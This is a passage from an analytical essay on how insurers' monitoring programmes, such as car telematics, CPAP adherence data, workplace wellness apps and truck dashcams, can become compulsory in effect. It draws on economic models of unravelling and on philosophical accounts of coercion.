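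The average dislike of tracking, valued at $93, would not stop the process in the example, because the safest untracked driver can always save at least $100 until only one driver is left. Jin and Vasserman's estimates of this dislike ranged from $10 to $187, and even at $187 three of the five drivers would accept tracking. But real savings are smaller than those in the example. The average renewal discount in their study was 7%, or roughly $55 a year on a typical premium of about $780, and the discount for joining applied only to the first half-year. Riskier drivers also disliked tracking more, so the people with the least to gain from it were the hardest to persuade.

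Inertia is a larger obstacle. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer gives up $284 a year by not moving to another insurer. A driver who must change insurers to get a tracked policy faces both costs, which total $377. In the example, only the $400 driver would switch, and the other four would pay $900. First-time buyers don't face this obstacle because they have no insurer to leave. That may be one reason British black box policies are so often aimed at young drivers.

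The same inertia can hurt people who refuse. A customer who rarely shops around may accept a rising premium for years before leaving. The 2.7% surcharge in Jin and Vasserman's simulation applied only to new customers, who were already comparing quotes. They did not simulate a renewal surcharge for long-standing customers.

Competition protects drivers who refuse tracking as long as some insurer will cover them at the old price. In Jin and Vasserman's model, an insurer without rivals could force everyone into tracking by making refusal expensive enough, because liability cover is compulsory. Rivals can stop a single insurer from doing this, but the model keeps their prices fixed, and until late 2016 none of them offered tracking in the three states it covers. In the example, a rival that kept offering the three untracked drivers cover at $800 would lose an average of $200 on each and would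 eventually have to raise its price. Competition therefore offers less protection when many insurers are drawing away careful drivers at the same time.

Noise in the scores can prevent the process from starting. Suppose the insurer only half trusts the score, and so charges a tracked driver the midpoint between her own cost and the $800 average. The $400 driver then pays $600 and saves only $200. If avoiding tracking is worth $250 to her, she refuses, and so does everyone else.

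Insurers and employers also learn little from a person's silence while most people are silent. If 15% of drivers complete tracking and make 22% fewer claims than the rest, as the drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study did, then those who decline cost only about 3% more to insure than the average driver. An insurer that charged them much more would lose them to a rival.

People also refuse monitoring for different reasons. Lin distinguishes consumers who withhold data because they value privacy for its own sake from those who want to conceal something about themselves, such as risky drivers who avoid telematics. The more people refuse on principle, the less an insurer can infer from any one refusal. This protection weakens as tracking becomes normal and fewer careful people refuse.

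In 2021 Jin and Vasserman concluded that drivers' dislike of tracking, helped by competition, was keeping the untracked group from unravelling. In a revised abstract they omit that conclusion and instead stress that reluctance limits how much an insurer can later profit from the drivers it has tracked. Their estimates still show why unravelling was slow at one insurer between 2012 and 2016, when few people had heard of such programmes, but they are weaker evidence about a market in which half the drivers are tracked.

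### A fixed price for people who decline

A ban on requiring tracking, like Maryland's, does not prevent unravelling, which can happen even when nobody requires anything, as in the five-driver example. Peppet compares three other kinds of rule. A law can forbid firms to ask for information, but people who benefit from disclosing it will volunteer it anyway, as the student's rival did. A law can forbid people to disclose it, but in the United States such a law would often violate freedom of speech. Peppet thinks the most promising option is to forbid firms to use the information. For example, a 2008 US law prohibits health insurers from using genetic information, so they cannot give a discount for a good test result or a penalty for a missing one.

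For tracking, such a rule could require insurers to give a neutral score to anyone who declines. Most of the Maryland insurers already do something similar when one member of a household refuses. In the example, the strictest version would fix the untracked price at $800, its level before tracking. If every driver would pay up to $250 to avoid tracking, only the $400 driver would then agree to be tracked.

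The insurer would lose money on the four untracked drivers, however, because they cost $3,600 and pay $3,200. It could recover some of the shortfall by charging the tracked driver more than her cost, but she would go back to the untracked policy if it charged her more than $550. It would therefore lose at least $250 by offering tracking, and would do better not to offer it unless the device prevented at least that much in claims. The rule would discourage insurers from using tracking merely to sort customers, but they could still profit from tracking that made driving much safer.

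Liu, Lu and Wang (2026), in *The Source of Data Value*, reach a similar conclusion about online marketplaces. In their model, shoppers can reveal data to get personalised prices or stay anonymous and pay the standard one. If everyone was already buying, disclosure by some shoppers can raise the price for those who stay anonymous, and consumers as a group lose. Capping the anonymous price at its level before data collection protects every shopper, and the marketplace then offers the data service only where it creates new sales. Sellers in this model base prices on what customers will pay rather than what those customers cost to serve, so the model supports the case for neutral scores only by analogy. But compulsory car insurance resembles the harmful case, since nearly every driver already buys it.

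A fixed price also has drawbacks. The $400 driver would keep paying $800, and Peppet calls such rules paternalistic because they stop careful people from earning a discount that both they and the insurer want. A regulator would also have to keep estimating what untracked drivers would have paid if tracking did not exist. That is easy in the first year but much harder after ten, when repair costs, traffic and the mix of customers have all changed.

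### Italy's compulsory discount

Italian law, by contrast, obliges insurers to give a discount to customers who accept a black box. Adoption has fallen despite the discount, which suggests that a reliable reward is not enough to start unravelling. In 2022 IVASS, the Italian insurance supervisor, put the share of car liability policies with a box at 21.5%, down from about 23% a year earlier. IVASS (2025) reported a share of 17.8% for policies signed in the last quarter of 2024, and the trade publication Insurance Trade put it at 17.7% by the end of 2025.

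According to the same 2022 release, customers with a box paid on average 43.4% less than the insurer's list price, and customers without one paid 33.3% less. On a list price of €600, that is about €340 with a box and €400 without. Part of this difference reflects where people with boxes live, since discounts of every kind were largest in Naples, where boxes are also common. The box itself therefore probably saves an individual driver less.

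The share of policies with a box varies widely between provinces. At the end of 2025, it was 59.5% in the southern province of Caserta and 48.1% in Naples, in the same region. In 2022, it was 65.5% in Caserta and 4.4% in Bolzano, in the far north. Insurance is also expensive in Naples, where the average policy in early 2026 cost €257 more than in Aosta, the cheapest province, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Car insurance, average price at €423* (2026).

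This pattern fits the five-driver example. A discount of 15% is worth €45 on a €300 premium and €105 on a €700 one. If people in both places dislike tracking equally, more of them will accept the box where insurance is expensive. But insurers have their own reasons to promote boxes in some areas. AGCM, the Italian competition authority, says insurers can use the boxes to find out a driver's real risk, gather evidence about who caused a crash and guard against fraud. An insurer that suspects many false claims in an area may press its customers there to accept a box, however safely they drive. Even in Caserta, about two policies in five have no box.

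The example also predicts that people who refuse will pay more, and the Italian evidence on this is indirect. Cosconati (2024), in a presentation on the supervisor's price survey, analysed 10 million contracts. Premiums fell by 32% between 2014 and 2022. After adjusting for changes in customers and contract terms, including the spread of boxes, the fall was 22%, which came from forces such as competition and efficiency. The 22% is a single trend for all contracts, so prices may have fallen less for untracked policies than for tracked ones. But a large rise for people without a box, as in the example, would be hard to reconcile with so steep an overall fall.

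Tracking could matter more if Italy changes how insurers set prices. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that in 2026 the cabinet approved a bill that would let the government reform compulsory car insurance, with aims that include rewarding safe driving and making premiums depend less on a driver's region. If insurers could rely less on where a driver lives, they would have more reason to want data on how she drives, and refusing to share it could then count more heavily against her.

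### When a similar driver discloses

People who refuse tracking can also be affected by data about drivers who resemble them. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) models a shop that passes information about a customer to an insurer. In its example, the insurer can charge 1, which everyone will pay, or 3, which only people who value cover highly will pay. The insurer expects to earn more by charging 3 whenever it believes the chance that the customer values cover highly is above one in three.

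Suppose the insurer puts that chance at 32% for a woman who has shared nothing, and charges her the low price. It learns that a customer much like her values cover highly, raises its estimate to 35%, and triples her price. Someone whose estimate dropped below one in three would get the low price instead. In Sun's model, only people who already had a good price are at risk, and those whose estimate only just crosses the line lose most. The shop ignores these effects because it does not bear them. Sun builds on Acemoglu and colleagues (2022), who found that platforms collect too much data because individuals do not consider what their own data reveal about others.

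Sun's effect disappears under perfect competition, when sellers cannot charge more to customers who are willing to pay more. The unravelling in the five-driver example persists because the price there is based on the cost of claims, so even an insurer that makes no profit has to charge more when careful drivers leave. Real insurers have some freedom to overcharge customers who rarely switch, so a driver who refuses tracking could face both effects. Some insurers in Maryland use tracking data to support proposals for new rates, which may apply to customers who never enrolled.

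Sun's preferred remedy is to let each customer veto the use of other people's records in setting her price. In the model, this works better than a ban on sharing or no rule at all, because customers block the uses that hurt them and allow those that help. In practice, the insurer would also have to ignore the veto itself, because if it could treat a veto as a bad sign, the customer would be in the same position as the seller who says nothing about the oranges.

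## When a choice becomes compulsory in effect

Unravelling raises the price of refusing to be monitored, but a higher price does not always force anyone to accept. People turn down discounts every day and pay a little more. Monitoring becomes compulsory in effect, even though no law requires it, when three conditions hold together:

- The person needs the contract. Without it she would lose something basic, such as her income, her medical treatment or her legal right to drive.
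- Nobody offers her a similar contract without monitoring at a price she can afford.
- She cannot bargain the monitoring away.

If any of these conditions fails, she has a way out. A gym may insist that members wear tracking wristbands, but people can live without a gym. A driver needs insurance, but she can switch if another insurer will cover her without tracking for $30 more. A haulage firm that is short of staff may switch off the cab camera for an experienced driver who asks. In such cases the monitoring is an ordinary incentive or, at worst, a nuisance.

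The same clause can compel one customer and leave another free, because people's needs and budgets differ. Suppose a tracked policy costs $800 and the cheapest untracked one costs $1,000. Refusing tracking costs a driver who earns $60,000 about 0.3% of her income. For a driver who earns $15,000 and spends all of it on rent, food and bills, the same $200 is 1.3% of her income, and she may not have it. A contract's wording is therefore not enough to determine whether its monitoring is compulsory in effect, which depends on what else the customer could buy and how much she has to spend.

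### Threats and offers

Philosophers usually use the word "coercion" more narrowly. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener traces much of the modern discussion to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick about threats. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she agrees. To tell them apart, we need to compare the proposal with a baseline situation. Nozick considered two baselines: what would normally happen, and what morality requires.

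An example from Nozick shows that the two baselines can give different answers. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick used the baseline that the slave would prefer, so he counted it as a threat.

Suppose an insurer tells a 19-year-old, "Fit our tracking box or we will not cover you." Insurers routinely turn applicants away, and few people think any one company owes him a policy. If he refuses, he is no worse off than before, so the insurer is making an offer whether the baseline is what normally happens or what he is owed. It would be a threat if he were entitled to cover without the box, for instance by law.

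Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory is stricter. It holds that a proposal coerces only if it is wrongful and the person is morally entitled to give in to it. A lawful insurer's proposal will rarely meet both conditions, even when the applicant has nowhere else to go. Other philosophers think that offers can coerce too. For Zimmerman, an offer coerces if the person making it actively keeps the other from something better. Insurers that agreed among themselves to stop selling untracked policies would fit this account. Feinberg thought an offer could coerce without such interference, when a person must either accept it or suffer an unacceptable consequence.

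Effective compulsion is closest to Feinberg's idea, but it does not imply that the insurer did anything wrong. An honest insurer that charges customers only what they cost to insure may still be the only one a driver can afford. Effective compulsion also does not make a contract void. Kiener notes that even philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they need a value judgement to decide when it invalidates consent. But effective compulsion does undermine the argument that a customer must be happy with the monitoring because she signed.

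*Coercive Wage Offers* explains that, on theories like Nozick's, an employer who offers work does not coerce the people who accept it. On these theories, a firm that hires only drivers who agree to a camera does not coerce them, however few other jobs they can find.

### Terms that nobody negotiates

Most people never negotiate an insurance policy or a phone contract. In 1943 the legal scholar Friedrich Kessler wrote a celebrated article on "contracts of adhesion", which one side drafts and the other can only take or leave. Open Casebook's *Introduction*, from a contract law textbook, describes how the stronger party dictates such terms to a weaker one who needs goods or services.

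Take-it-or-leave-it contracts, also called adhesive contracts, are usually binding. *Rediscovering Subjectivity in Contracts* states that a contract is not unenforceable just because it is adhesive. Most do little harm, because a customer who cannot change one company's clause can often buy from another. A monitoring term in such a contract matters much more if every affordable seller uses it and the customer cannot go without what they sell.

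### The law behind the bargain

The idea that private bargains involve coercion is much older than tracking devices. Hale's *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) responds to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government could expose people to very little coercion by limiting itself to tasks such as preventing violence and enforcing contracts.

Hale considered a person who has no money and must eat. No law forbids eating as such, but property law forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else. To grow his own food he would need land, and to make goods to sell he would need machinery, but these have owners too. So he must work for an owner on the owner's terms. Hale concluded, "It is the law that coerces him into wage-work under penalty of starvation."

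Buying a bag of peanuts for five cents has the same structure, but the penalty for refusing is trivial. The pressure a seller or employer can apply depends on how bad the other person's next best option is. Hale wrote that an employer's threat to withhold wages works in proportion to the difficulty of finding another job.

The law's part is easier to see in car insurance, because driving uninsured is illegal. A person who can reach her job only by car must accept some insurer's terms. The statute doesn't mention tracking apps, but its penalties make them harder to refuse. Hale also pointed out that customers and workers can apply pressure themselves by withholding their money or labour. Monitoring terms should therefore be weakest where customers can switch easily or workers are scarce.

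In *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects that Hale's reasoning counts too many acts as coercion. If every legally protected refusal is coercion, then a person who declines to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it. Hale might have accepted this, because he insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. But a regulator has to decide which monitoring terms to worry about, and a definition that covers every transaction doesn't help. Zwolinski suggests judging coercion by how much the lost option matters, what alternatives remain and how direct the compulsion is. The conditions of need and affordability serve much the same purpose here.

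### Discount or penalty?

Insurers usually describe monitoring as a way to earn a reward, while critics say it makes people pay for privacy. Suppose the insurer that charges tracked drivers $800 and everyone else $1,000 charged everyone $900 before the programme began, and a rival now sells untracked cover for $850.

| Baseline | Accepting tracking | Refusing tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's list price, $1,000 | saves $200 | costs nothing extra |
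| Tracked price, $800 | saves nothing | costs $200 extra |
| Everyone's price last year, $900 | saves $100 | costs $100 extra |
| Rival's untracked price, $850 | saves $50 | costs $150 extra, unless she switches |

Every row describes the same two prices. The list price is a poor baseline because the insurer controls it. If the insurer raised it to $1,200 without changing what tracked drivers pay, the advertised discount would grow from 20% to 33%.

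Last year's price is harder to manipulate, but it can mislead too. If repair costs rose by 8%, the $900 policy would have cost $972 anyway, so only $28 of the $100 increase comes from the programme. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, summarises a more general objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that comparisons with the normal course of events are unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

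West Virginia's Public Employees Insurance Agency (PEIA), which insures the state's public workers, shows how quickly the normal course of events can change. From July 2015, it added $500 to a member's deductible (the amount a patient pays before cover starts) if they had not completed a yearly health task. Slides from PEIA's *Benefit Coordinator Quarterly Workshop* (2018) list this under the heading "Penalty" for the first three years, then list rewards of up to $300 for members who take part in the fourth. A member used to the $500 charge could see its removal as a reward, while one who remembered 2014 would see it as a return to normal.

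According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. If critics say that a programme harmed the people who refused it, the right comparison is with what those people would have paid had it never existed. If the complaint is that they were overcharged, their insurance claims are the better guide. Neither comparison shows whether a driver could have refused, which depends only on the cheapest untracked offer and her budget. If she cannot afford $1,000 for untracked cover, she is no freer to refuse tracking because the insurer calls the $200 difference a discount.

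### Car insurers that accept only tracked drivers

This dispute does not arise with some insurers, because they sell only tracked policies. Consumers' Checkbook, a US consumer organisation, names Root and Metromile as insurers that require every customer to sign up for monitoring. In February 2026 the Maryland Insurance Administration (2026) told a state Senate committee that prominent car makers and several smaller technology-based insurers licensed in Maryland also require it.

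Drivers need car insurance, and an applicant to one of these companies cannot negotiate the tracking away. But most drivers can easily choose another insurer. Nine of the ten largest US insurers offer tracking, according to Consumers' Checkbook, and most insurers make it optional. Almost all the companies in the Maryland Insurance Administration's survey called their programmes completely voluntary. Insurance Business' *Maryland insurance commissioner expresses support for telematics bill* cites a Consumer Federation of America figure that 60% of US policyholders decline telematics over privacy. That many refusals is good evidence that tracking is still an ordinary incentive for most American drivers.

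The exception is a driver whose record or address makes every other quote unaffordable. An insurer that requires tracking may be her only way to drive legally. Banning that requirement might not help her, because it could remove her one affordable offer without producing another. Maryland's regulator took no position on the part of a 2026 bill that would have stopped insurers from requiring tracking, but warned that it might leave the state with fewer telematics products.

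### Young drivers in Britain

Young drivers in Britain are a harder case, because they pay the highest premiums and cannot change the terms of a black box policy. Whether the box is compulsory in effect depends on the price difference between the cheapest policy with one and the cheapest without.

Miss G, the customer who complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, said that replacing her cancelled black box policy cost her £1,000 more. That probably overstates the extra cost of insurance without tracking, because insurers often charge more to people whose last policy was cancelled. But many people on a first wage couldn't afford even half that amount.

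A student in London can take the bus until insurance gets cheaper, but an apprentice whose shift starts at six in a village without buses doesn't have that option. He might persuade a parent to add him to a family policy, buy a car that is cheaper to insure, or move closer to work. If he can do none of these and cannot afford an ordinary policy, the monitoring box is in effect compulsory for him, though the student remains free to refuse it under the same insurer's terms.

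### Sleep machines that report on their users

People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep. The standard treatment is a CPAP machine, which blows air through a mask to keep the airway open and records how long the patient uses it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses these records to decide whether to keep covering the machine. According to *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP)* (2013), guidance from CGS, a company that handles Medicare claims, the programme first covers the machine for three months. To keep the cover, the patient must see a practitioner between the 31st and 91st day and show improvement, and the machine's data must show at least four hours' use on 70% of nights over 30 consecutive days.

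Medicare introduced the rule after demand boomed. Its payments for sleep studies almost quadrupled between 2001 and 2009, to $235 million, Sleep Review reports. Private insurers then adopted similar rules and checked data from patients' machines, sometimes without the patients' knowledge, according to ProPublica's *You Snooze, You Lose*.

Under this threshold, a patient can fail despite using the mask for more hours than one who passes. A patient who wears it for four hours on 21 nights and leaves it off for the other nine passes with 84 hours, while one who wears it for three hours and fifty minutes every night fails with 115 hours. *Positive airway pressure delivery*, a medical review, calls the threshold arbitrary. Another review, *Obstructive sleep apnea therapy for cardiovascular risk reduction*, cites data on 789,260 US patients, of whom 72.6% met the standard in the first 90 days.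 About 216,000 did not, though some of them may have qualified later.

These patients need treatment and cannot bargain over the four hours, but they do have other options. Noridian's *Clinician Checklist for Positive Airway Pressure (PAP) Devices* directs patients who fail the requirement to repeat the sleep study in a facility, which takes time and another night away from home. Patients can also buy their own equipment, which costs several hundred dollars with accessories, according to an interview broadcast by WFSU (2018). A patient with savings can therefore avoid the monitoring, but one on a small pension may not be able to.

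The private insurers' version fits the definition of effective compulsion well, while Medicare's fits only loosely because it is a government rule. The insurers' version is also easier to defend than most monitoring, because it checks whether patients use something the insurer is paying for. Kristine Grow, a spokeswoman for the insurers' trade association, told ProPublica that a cheaper therapy may make more sense for people who leave the machine off. When asked why insurers could not rely on doctors to verify use, she did not know. Medicare also limits how long the intrusion lasts, since suppliers can stop documenting adherence to the target after the first three months, according to Noridian's *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP) Devices*.

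### West Virginia's teachers and Go365

In January 2018 PEIA moved its health tasks onto Go365, a points programme with a phone app. Members could earn points by tracking steps or, according to Labor Notes' *West Virginia Teachers Launch Statewide Strike*, by sending in photographs of healthy behaviour. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *What Would 'Fixing' PEIA Really Look Like?* reports that members without enough points faced an extra $25 a month in premiums and $500 on the deductible. Labor Notes instead describes the $25 as the charge for missing the targets and the $500 as the charge for opting out.

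PEIA members could earn all the points they needed in the first year without counting steps, according to PEIA's own points table. Completing the health questionnaire for the first time earned 1,000 points and submitting health screening results earned another 2,000, which met the 3,000-point requirement. But the questionnaire covered weight, eating habits and stress, and the screening measured blood pressure, blood glucose, cholesterol and body mass, so members would have found it hard to earn enough points without disclosing medical details. *PEIA Go365 Information Plan Year Changes*, a notice from the teachers' union AFT-West Virginia, describes a stricter rule for members who had missed the previous year's goals. They had to submit blood results within the healthy range, or a doctor's statement, by 15 May.

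Refusing could cost up to $800 a year, or 1.8% of the average teacher's salary of $44,700 reported by e-WV, an online encyclopedia of the state. Many teachers could have paid that, though not easily. Leaving the plan was harder. AlterNet's *'A Redneck Revolution'* (2018) describes school staff and retirees whose only option for health cover was PEIA. Jennifer McCallister, a teacher interviewed by West Virginia Public Broadcasting, was married to another teacher, so neither could switch to a plan from the other's employer. She said the couple had accepted modest pay because good benefits were part of the deal. If that deal is the baseline, the new charges took away something they had already earned.

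PEIA's director, Ted Cheatham, defended the programme by saying that many members did not want to be accountable for their health and did not realise that this raised what they paid. West Virginia has some of the highest rates of obesity, diabetes and hypertension in the country, and everyone in the plan shares the cost. But it is doubtful that such programmes lower that cost. An article on the website of PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, calls the evidence that they save money "paltry".

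No single teacher could have negotiated the term away, but teachers and other public workers got rid of it together. PEIA dropped the penalties within a month, after a public outcry. A nine-day strike over pay and health costs followed, and PEIA then cancelled the Go365 contract. Workers can therefore bargain together over a term that is compulsory for each of them alone. Retirees with no union could not strike and had to rely on the workers. PEIA was also a state body, and its public hearings gave members a forum that customers of a private insurer usually lack.

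### John Hancock's life insurance

Barlyn (2018), in *John Hancock Will Only Sell Interactive Life Insurance with Fitness Data Tracking*, reported that John Hancock, one of North America's largest life insurers, would stop selling traditional policies. Every policy now came with Vitality, a programme that rewards exercise and healthy eating. Customers did not have to log anything to be covered, so the terms were much less compulsory than the headline suggests.

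The free version, Vitality GO, does not affect premiums, according to the company's page John Hancock Vitality. John Hancock (2018) announced that the paid version, Vitality PLUS, cost $2 a month on many policies and could take up to 15% off the premium. The maximum discount is now 25%. Customers who dislike the programme can ignore it or buy from a competitor, since John Hancock calls itself the only US life insurer to offer Vitality. No law requires life insurance, although a parent with a mortgage may feel a strong need for it.

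This is an ordinary incentive, except that the insurer measures customers' savings against the price it sets for its own policy without Vitality PLUS. On some term policies, which cover a fixed number of years, it includes the cost of PLUS in the premium, so a buyer who never opens the app still pays for the programme. John Hancock (2025) reported that nearly 90% of eligible members had earned savings, but it counted anyone who had reached Silver status at least once and left out policies that had ended.

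Privacy advocates quoted by Barlyn feared that insurers might later raise rates for people who do not take part. The industry replied that it is heavily regulated and must justify increases with actuarial evidence. This requirement is weak protection against unravelling, because unravelling raises the average claims of untracked customers, which gives insurers the evidence they need to raise those customers' rates.

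### The case for fair exchange

Those who defend such terms can draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes his view that a seller's conditions are not coercion unless that particular seller's services are crucial to the buyer's existence or to what she most values. Hayek thought sellers rarely had such control. By this standard, a driver with twenty insurers to choose from is free, but if all twenty require tracking, she has no more choice about being tracked than if there were only one.

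A better defence is that a monitored contract can leave the person who signs it better off. Suppose Owen, who is 18, can afford £1,800 for car insurance, but every insurer quotes him £2,400, so he does not drive. A new company then offers him cover for £1,700 with a black box. All three conditions for effective compulsion now hold, because he needs a car for work, cannot afford an untracked policy and cannot negotiate. Yet the new company took no options away from him, and a ban on its policy would leave him unable to afford insurance again.

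Priya, also 18, has the same budget and the same need for a car. Last year she could have bought an untracked policy for £1,750. Then careful young drivers moved to black box policies, the untracked price rose to £2,400, and she too bought a black box policy, for £1,700. She pays £50 less than an untracked policy would have cost her last year, but she can no longer afford to avoid monitoring.

Owen and Priya have the same policy at the same price, and neither can refuse the box. The fair exchange argument holds for Owen, but it holds for Priya only if £50 makes up for the monitoring, and she never got to decide whether it does. A ban on black box policies would hurt Owen, and would help Priya only if careful drivers returned to ordinary policies and brought the price back down to something she could pay. A regulator cannot tell from today's quotes how many drivers are in each position.

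## Monitoring passed from insurer to employer to worker

Owen and Priya each signed the policy that put a box in their cars, but truck drivers usually work in front of a camera because of a policy their employer signed. The insurer asks the trucking company for cameras, and the company installs them to get cover. The driver is not a party to the policy, so he cannot negotiate its terms, and he gets none of the discount unless his employer shares it.

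A flow-down clause requires one party to a contract to pass a requirement on to its own workers or subcontractors. An invented example is "The insured must ensure that every driver of a covered truck, including subcontractors, keeps the camera running while the truck is moving." To comply, the insured company has to put a matching term in its employment contracts and subcontracts. An insurer can get much the same result by requiring a camera in each truck, because the camera will record whoever is driving.

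### How one jury award raises every fleet's premium

The chain from insurer to employer to worker often starts with a lawsuit. When a truck injures someone in the United States, the victim can sue the trucking company, and juries sometimes award more than $10 million, which the industry calls a "nuclear verdict". In Transport Topics' *Trucking and Insurance* (2025), Nick Saeger of the insurer Sentry compares these verdicts to tornadoes. Insurers know that some will happen but not which companies they will hit, so they raise prices for everyone. If an insurer covers 10,000 trucks and expects to pay one $20 million award a year, it has to add $2,000 to the premium for each truck, including the ones that never crash.

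Companies also settle ordinary cases for more because they fear a huge award. ATRI (2026), the research arm of the American Trucking Associations, found that liability premiums rose 18.6% between 2021 and 2024, to 10.2 cents a mile, although the crash rate for heavy trucks fell 2.6%. Over the same period, the fleets it surveyed reported a 33.1% rise in liability losses per mile. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) reports that the premium was 10.6 cents in 2025 and that insurers lost money on commercial vehicles in nine of the last ten years.

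A trade body has an obvious interest in blaming lawyers. Transport Topics' *What Fleets Can Do About Rising Insurance Costs in 2026* quotes a manager at the insurer Nationwide who also blames expensive repairs and more frequent accidents. The accident explanation is hard to reconcile with falling crash rates, but expensive repairs would raise the cost of each crash, as large awards do.

Insurers like cameras because video can resolve disputes about fault. One defence lawyer told Transport Topics that he might send a favourable video to the opposing lawyer and ask whether they still want the case. Footage that shows the truck driver was at fault is also useful, because the insurer can settle early. Cameras can also prevent crashes if software flags tailgating or phone use and a manager coaches the driver.

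A company that has the footage can't safely ignore it. Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* reports legal experts' warning that if coaching repeatedly fails, juries may take this as a sign of a negligent safety programme. Companies that install cameras to satisfy an insurer therefore have a strong reason to score and discipline drivers too.

### How many insurers insist on cameras

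Brokers' accounts of how many insurers require cameras or other telematics are inconsistent. Gallagher's article on construction fleets says "some" in its text but "most" in its summary. Woodruff Sawyer's *Can Cameras in Fleet Vehicles Lower Your Insurance Premiums?*, an almost identical article, says "some" in both places.

"Some" fits the other evidence better, including ATRI's survey, in which only about a third of insurers required even a road-facing camera. The requirement may have spread since then. The head of transport at the broker RPS told Snape (2026), in *Commercial trucking braces for more volatility*, that some insurers will not cover a fleet unless it shares its data, and that this is particularly common in specialised insurance programmes. Another broker, Brown & Brown, says in its *2026 Market Trends* that insurers increasingly require telematics data before they quote or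 renew. Neither broker gives a percentage.

A few insurance providers publish their monitoring requirements. Cover Whale's *Driver Safety Program* (2023) required a camera facing both the road and the driver on every truck liability policy. Cover Whale lent the camera for free. It warned drivers who triggered too many alerts, and if they did not improve, it gave notice that it would cancel the policy within 35 days. Its later terms let a fleet choose between a road-facing camera, for which the fleet now pays an annual fee, and a data link to a logging device already in the truck. A fleet that refuses both loses its cover.

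Cover Whale therefore stopped requiring that drivers be filmed but still required their driving data. Drivers' discomfort may have played a part. In a 2023 survey of 162 drivers whom it insured and filmed, 72% felt that the cameras improved their safety, but 86% worried about their privacy. Under its underwriting guidelines, Cover Whale targets fleets of 1 to 25 trucks, so the data requirement applies mostly to small businesses, where the person who signs the policy may also be the driver.

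Not every compulsory camera involves AI monitoring. RISCOM's *Dash Cam Program*, from another provider of truck insurance, requires a fleet whose policy depends on cameras to send an invoice, photographs of at least two trucks and a statement that every camera works. A simple road-facing camera that saves video to a memory card meets the program's minimum standard. It records a crash without scoring anyone, so the share of insurers that require cameras overstates the share that require AI monitoring.

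Drivers' own accounts are anecdotal. In a post on a truckers' forum, *Insurance requiring dashcam to get authority* (Regional, 2024), a driver setting up his own business complained that many insurers would not cover him without a dashcam and that some wanted access to his log book. A driver from Pennsylvania replied that this was new to him.

Another post, *O/O insurance question*, describes a requirement passing from one contract to another. The writer owned his truck but leased it to a larger carrier and bought his liability insurance through that carrier. He refused the carrier's camera because his lease did not mention one and he did not want the company listening to his conversations. Several months later, the carrier told him that the insurance required it. He asked whether he could buy his own policy instead. He could not tell whether the insurer had really required the camera or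 the carrier had only said so to persuade him.

### Discounts for fleets

Large insurers more often encourage monitoring by offering a discount. In November 2025, GEICO (2025) and the camera company Motive announced that new commercial customers could save up to 10% by installing Motive's products and sharing data from their dashcams and logging devices. The offer began in some states and was due to reach the rest during 2026. Motive said it already had similar partnerships with more than 40 insurers, insurance agents and captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover.

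The terms make the offer less generous. Customers who fail to complete the setup can lose the discount, according to GEICO's *DriveEasy Pro Help Center*. For vehicles that use GEICO's plug-in recorder, the driving data can lower or raise the renewal price by up to 10%. For heavy trucks, GEICO also lends a free camera that faces only the road. Progressive gives at least 5% off to truckers who share data from a preferred brand of logging device and 3% to those with other brands, and their rates can later go up or down.

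Few of the smallest operators have gone as far as buying a policy priced by use. Overdrive's *Dashcams, ELDs, data* (2026) reports that 12% of the truck owners it surveyed early that year had one.

Since January 2026, Louisiana has required insurers to reduce liability premiums for commercial vehicles that have both a dashcam and telematics, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 19 (HB 549)* (2025). Fleets do not have to install cameras. The size of the reduction must match the evidence on claims. To keep the discount, a fleet can sign an affidavit each year that it kept the equipment running, instead of handing over records of individual drivers. The law exempts surplus lines insurers, which cover risks that ordinary insurers turn down. Insurers must also report any change in claims that they attribute to the equipment, and the first state summary is due in June 2027.

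Some in the industry want to go beyond discounts. Matteo Carbone, who earlier studied telematics programmes with Taub, and JD Hassan of Azuga argued in Carrier Management in April 2026 that dashcams should become an underwriting standard, with insurers subsidising small fleets. Azuga sells fleet monitoring systems, so it would gain from one. Peter Berg of the broker TrueNorth predicted to Transport Topics that AI cameras would become almost a requirement because running without them would cost too much. If he is right, that would be unravelling among companies. The insurer Nirvana already connects to a fleet's systems before quoting a price, and its head of marketing complains that ordinary pricing makes the safest fleets subsidise the riskiest.

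### What the fleet saves

A company that can choose whether to install cameras will compare the insurance discount with the price of the camera. According to RISCOM, a basic dashcam costs between $50 and more than $500. Systems that upload video also have a monthly fee per vehicle. The table assumes a $500 camera, a 10% discount and a truck that drives 100,000 miles a year. The small-fleet premium comes from Truck Driver News' *Truck insurance up despite fewer crashes, more safety tech*.

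| | Average across the industry | Fleets of 5 to 25 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Premium per mile, 2024 | 10.2 cents | 20.3 cents |
| Premium per truck per year | $10,200 | $20,300 |
| Value of a 10% discount | $1,020 | $2,030 |
| Highest monthly fee at which the camera pays for itself in the first year | $43 | $128 |

The average truck drove 85,991 miles in 2025. At that year's rate of 10.6 cents a mile, its premium was about $9,115, so a 10% discount would be worth $912. A 3% discount would be worth $273, which would not cover a $500 camera in the first year. Sharing data from a logging device the truck already has costs almost nothing, which is probably why insurers find it easier to ask for.

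The sum leaves out the time managers spend reviewing clips and the largest possible gains. Overdrive describes an owner with one truck who faced a premium of $20,000 to $23,000 after a serious crash. Records of generally safe driving got him a quote nearly $7,000 lower. Paying the full amount could have put him out of business at the time.

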